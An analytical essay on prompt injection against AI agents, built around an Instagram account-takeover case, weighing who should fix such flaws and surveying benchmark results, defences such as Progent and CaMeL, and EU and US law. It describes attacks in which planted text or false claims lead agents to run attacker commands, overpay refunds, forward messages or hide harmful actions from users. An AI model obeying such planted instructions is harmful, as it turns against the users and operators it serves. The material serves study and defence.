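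Researchers reply that victims suffer the same harm whatever a company calls the behaviour. The Next Web points out that a thief can do as much with a token stolen through prompt injection as with one stolen through a buffer overflow. This argument is strong when an attacker has taken someone's data or account, and companies mostly concede it in their own rules. But it gives little reason to accept reports of jailbreaks that produce only rude text, since these may have no victim.

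Intended behaviour can also make an ordinary flaw more dangerous, and Microsoft already accounts for this when it rates flaws in Windows. If an attacker can combine a vulnerability with "By-Design" behaviour to do more harm, Microsoft rates the vulnerability by that greater harm. Under this rule, the faulty address check in the Instagram case would be rated by the account takeovers it allowed, even though sending reset links was the assistant's job.

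## Who has to fix the problem

Once a company accepts that a flaw is real, someone has to fix it, and several parties involved in an agent could usually do so. The model developer can train the model to behave differently. The agent builder chooses the agent's instructions and tools and decides when it must stop and ask for confirmation. The owner of the back-end service, such as an account database, controls the permissions and checks that apply to every request. The organisation or person using the agent decides which accounts, files and data it may access.

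One company can have several of these roles. An operator may build its own agent on another company's model, or buy a finished agent and only adjust its instructions.

### Which party each label points to

Calling the problem a "jailbreak" implies that the model developer should fix it, because the attacker got around the model's training. If it is called "missing authorization" instead, the implication is that the fix belongs to the owner of the service, whose code should have refused the request.

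There is no agreement on who should fix prompt injection. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) call models' overconfidence and obsequiousness "training choices", which makes them the developer's responsibility. They blame poor engineering for models' lack of an "interruption reflex", the habit of pausing when something seems wrong. But they also write that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science", which would mean that no company can fully provide it yet.

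The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, puts much of the burden on users. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, tested agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI on a common task for both, checking someone else's code for security problems. Instructions planted in the code led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. The institute believes that developers cannot fix this in the model and that deployers will struggle to prevent it with safeguards around the model. It therefore advises against using agents for sensitive work such as cyber defence.

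The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called on designers, builders and operators to restrict an AI component's access to internal systems and limit what it can do there, according to SecurityBrief UK. The centre's David C wrote that prompt injection "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance", The Record reports, so an operator can't leave the problem entirely to a vendor.

In the Instagram case, Meta developed the model, built the agent and owned the back-end service, so the repair was its job whatever the flaw was called. The label affected only whether people blamed Meta's AI or its ordinary software, which still mattered because Meta was selling AI agents. Check Point wrote that this was "not necessarily a jailbreak story" but "an authorization story", which sounds like Meta's explanation. However, Check Point also asked why the chatbot could help with account recovery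 at all, and concluded that an AI system can create a security risk simply by being "trusted too much". The agent's designers could therefore still be at fault even if the flaw was an authorization problem.

The people who lost their accounts had none of these roles, and many had probably never used the assistant. Of the protections they could have switched on, only two-factor authentication is known to have worked.

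### An example with three firms

Suppose three firms divide the roles that Meta combined. A photo-storage company keeps its customers' accounts and runs the service that resets their passwords. It buys a support agent from an agent company, which built the agent on a model from a model company. A stranger asks the agent to send a reset link for someone else's account to a new email address. The agent passes the username and the new address to the reset service, which sends the link.

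The model company could train its model to refuse such requests more often. This would affect every business that uses the model, including those whose back ends already check addresses properly. The model would also turn away some honest customers, because their requests look the same as the stranger's.

The agent company could remove the address from the agent's reset tool, so that the agent could ask for a reset but not choose where the link goes. This is a small change if the reset service can look up the address itself. The company could also have the agent notify the old address and wait a day before acting, though that would delay honest owners too. Either change would protect only against requests made through this agent.

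The photo company could make the reset service refuse any address that the account's owner has not already confirmed, as in the pseudocode above. The code is short. Helping customers who have lost access to their old email would cost more, because the company must give them another way to prove who they are and perhaps pay staff to handle the difficult cases.

The table shows which repair would stop the next variant of the attack.

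| Variant | Train the model | Remove the address from the agent's tool | Check the address in the reset service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger rewords the request | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| A file that the agent reads contains an instruction to send the link | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| The stranger uses a web form or another company's agent | No | No | Yes |
| The stranger first gets the agent to add a new address to the account | Sometimes | No | No, unless adding an address requires its own check |
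| The stranger forges the proof of identity for customers who have lost their email | Rarely | No | No |

The photo company should make the main repair, because it has the account records and its check covers every route to the reset service. It is probably what the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. The agent company should still change its tool, because the photo company's check might fail, as Meta's did.

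The division of work depends on the task. If the photo company also lets the agent read and answer its support email, a planted instruction might make the agent forward customers' messages to an outsider. A check on reset addresses wouldn't prevent that. The model company could make the agent less likely to obey the instruction, the agent company could stop it from writing to anyone outside the conversation, and the photo company could give it access to fewer messages.

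The three firms also need to agree in advance on who verifies a customer's identity. Otherwise the agent company may assume that the reset service does it, while the photo company assumes that the agent already has. Adding a sentence to the contract to settle this would cost less than any of the repairs.

### Whether developers can make models resistant enough

Better training could not have supplied the missing fact in the Instagram case, but it might make planted instructions rare enough for other parties to worry less about them. Hofer and colleagues measured how well automated attacks work in AgentDojo. In each of four settings, such as banking and travel, they paired five ordinary tasks with four malicious ones, for a total of 80 pairs. Their most successful method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses one model to write planted text and another to score the agent's response, then keeps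 the most promising versions and rewrites them. It needs no access to the target's internal workings.

The attacks succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and just under 5% of the time against GPT-5. But the researchers ran the search four times, and for 30% of the task pairs at least one run produced a successful attack. A patient attacker could therefore eventually succeed on many tasks even when the average success rate is low.

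The attacks that worked on GPT-5 were also different. It mostly ignored text that claimed special authority, but it sometimes accepted planted text that resembled part of the job, such as a bill with payment instructions or a notice that a file had to be deleted before the calendar would accept new entries. GPT-5 often stopped an attack by asking the user for more details. The study covers only part of AgentDojo and one leading model, which is no longer among the newest.

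*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition organised with AI companies and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. For an attack to succeed in most of the 41 scenarios, the agent had to perform a harmful action and hide it from the user in its reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

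The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But it allowed only one planted text per attempt, with no chance to continue the conversation. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse in another test reported by Anthropic. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the results. An automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in 4.7% of coding cases on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed in about 38% of cases within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured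 rates are lower, so some cases were probably much harder to attack than others. The same model looks almost immune or quite vulnerable depending on who attacks it, how often and in what setting.

Newer models do better in some tests but not all. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. But even if all 720 had targeted a single model, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so roughly one indirect injection in 35 succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, also found successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

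Attack success rates also depend heavily on which models and tasks are tested. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer command-line jobs, such as fixing and deploying software, with attacks hidden in files, file names and program output. Success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, though many of the models were small or old, and the researchers ran each combination of model, task and attack only once. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method for making such results easier to interpret, which adapts the attack and isolates one variable at a time.

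Nguyen and colleagues also found that an agent builder can make attacks succeed much less often without retraining a model. On cases where attacks often succeeded, stricter instructions to the agent cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while filters designed for chatbots left it at about 44%. The instructions made some models worse at their ordinary work. Training on more attacks doesn't always help. In research described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026), it left agents easier to hijack, and a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated.

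Most of these tests use planted instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, also tested false claims. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives the authorised total as $1,074.99. If the agent believes the buyer, it still does the task it was given but refunds too much.

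The researchers built 90 such cases and justified the same harmful result in up to six ways, including a direct command, a made-up policy and a false statement about the current situation. Across five models without any defence, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average. A tool that detects and removes suspicious text reduced the success rate of direct commands to 2.4%, but false statements about the situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A developer who tests only with direct commands will therefore overestimate how safe the agent is. The tests did not include the newest models, and the user's request always named the source that should settle the matter, which real users often won't do.

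### Schneier's view and checks outside the model

After the Instagram takeovers, Schneier wrote that such attacks "cannot be blocked as a class". In January, he and Raghavan had written that vendors can block particular techniques once somebody discovers them, but that "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs". A reader supported this view in a comment on Schneier's Instagram post, arguing that a filter would have to understand everything the model understands, and that an attacker could encrypt a message so that the model can decode it but the filter cannot. Siu and colleagues also argue that filters can only improve so far, because the same text can be a legitimate command from one person and an attack from another.

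These arguments are convincing for defences that have to recognise an attack from its text. But another reader of the same post suggested that the service should send reset emails only to addresses the owner had set earlier, and that the AI should have no direct access to the reset tokens. Neither measure depends on recognising an attack. However a stranger talked the assistant into requesting a reset, the link would go to the owner.

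Schneier is therefore right that nobody can block every way of deceiving a chatbot, but an operator can block a class of outcomes. His conclusion that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery holds if the chatbot decides who owns an account, but is much less convincing if it only helps people fill in a request. Schneier himself has argued for defences beyond the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as only the first step of an attack, which gives defenders later steps to interrupt.

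Some experimental evidence supports checks outside the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models with 156 attacks for each defence. In one setup, ordinary code allowed only actions that fitted the user's task. The models tried to carry out the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, but the code let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

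Marking untrusted text and adding a detector reduced the rate at which the larger model obeyed the attacks to 0%, which was better than the outside check. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't show which defence would last longer against an attacker who kept adapting.

The quality of the code also matters. Meta's check was also outside the model, and it failed. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 working variations of their attacks, such as disguised web addresses and file paths. A simple list of permitted tools would have let 27 through. Basic checks on what the agent was about to do with each tool would have let 18 through. More careful checks would have let six through, and the strictest only one.

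Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies rules to each tool call. It reduced the attack success rate on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers tried only one attack designed to fool Progent, and they admit it may have been weak. Their company also builds security tools of this type.

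Progent did much worse against the Amazon team's false claims, as the table shows. "Ordinary tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detect and remove suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Apply rules to tool calls (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
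| Accept important values only from trusted fields (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely helped because the attacks used tools that the task required. The agent was allowed to pay a refund, and only the amount was wrong. CaMeL requires values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted sources, so it stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work. On AgentDojo, by contrast, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures Narisetty and colleagues collected. How much legitimate work a strict check blocks depends on how often that work requires the agent to act on something an outsider wrote.

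Schneier's claim is strongest for that kind of work. If an agent must read an email and add any meeting to a calendar, the email has to influence the action. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this area. Aljumaily and colleagues found that even their strictest check would allow a false report in a permitted file or a phishing link in a permitted email. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source entitled to set it, such as the order record for a refund. This can work where such a source exists.

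Asking a person to approve each action is a weak substitute. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker who controlled the model could keep sending requests until a tired reviewer approved a harmful one. Ordinary code that refused everything after a fixed number of requests would limit this. The researchers assumed how quickly reviewers tire, so the simulation shows a risk but not its size. The AI Now Institute also warns that "prompt fatigue" can make human oversight meaningless.

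### What the law requires whatever the label

Every US state has a breach-notification law, which generally requires a company to notify residents when an unauthorised person obtains certain kinds of personal information. Nebraska's law, for example, covers a username together with a password that opens an online account. The duty to notify is the same whether the intruder deceived a model or exploited a faulty check. Maine requires notice within 30 days after a company becomes aware of a breach and identifies its scope. Meta scheduled its notices for 19 days after the date it gave for discovering the takeovers.

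In the three-firm example, the photo company would normally have to notify its customers. A supplier that held the data on its behalf would have to tell the photo company. These laws make the breach public but generally don't specify which firm must repair the flaw.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act focuses more on the flaw itself. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available. The Act defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness, susceptibility or flaw, so a manufacturer could not avoid reporting simply by showing that its agent had followed instructions.

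The Act covers software sold or supplied in the EU, along with remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. Many ordinary websites and stand-alone cloud services fall outside it. If the photo company offered a phone app that relied on the reset service, it would probably have to report the attack, even though it had bought the agent from someone else. The Instagram takeovers happened before the reporting duty began. Most of the Act's other requirements, including those on secure design, apply from 11 December 2027.

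Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The duty falls on the provider of the system, which may be the agent builder rather than the model developer. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or credit scoring, but not those used for ordinary account recovery. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest.

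The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when supplied over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and cybersecurity requirements are relevant to that judgement. A product that works as designed can therefore still be defective if the design is unsafe. A hacker's contribution to the damage also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

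The directive covers only some kinds of harm to individuals, including injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A customer whose family photos the thief deleted might have a claim under the directive, but one who lost only privacy or a valuable username would not. More than one of the three firms could be liable for the same loss. The model company could try to show that any defect in its model resulted from the design of the agent that used it. The firms may divide the cost among themselves by contract, but the contract cannot take away the customer's claim.
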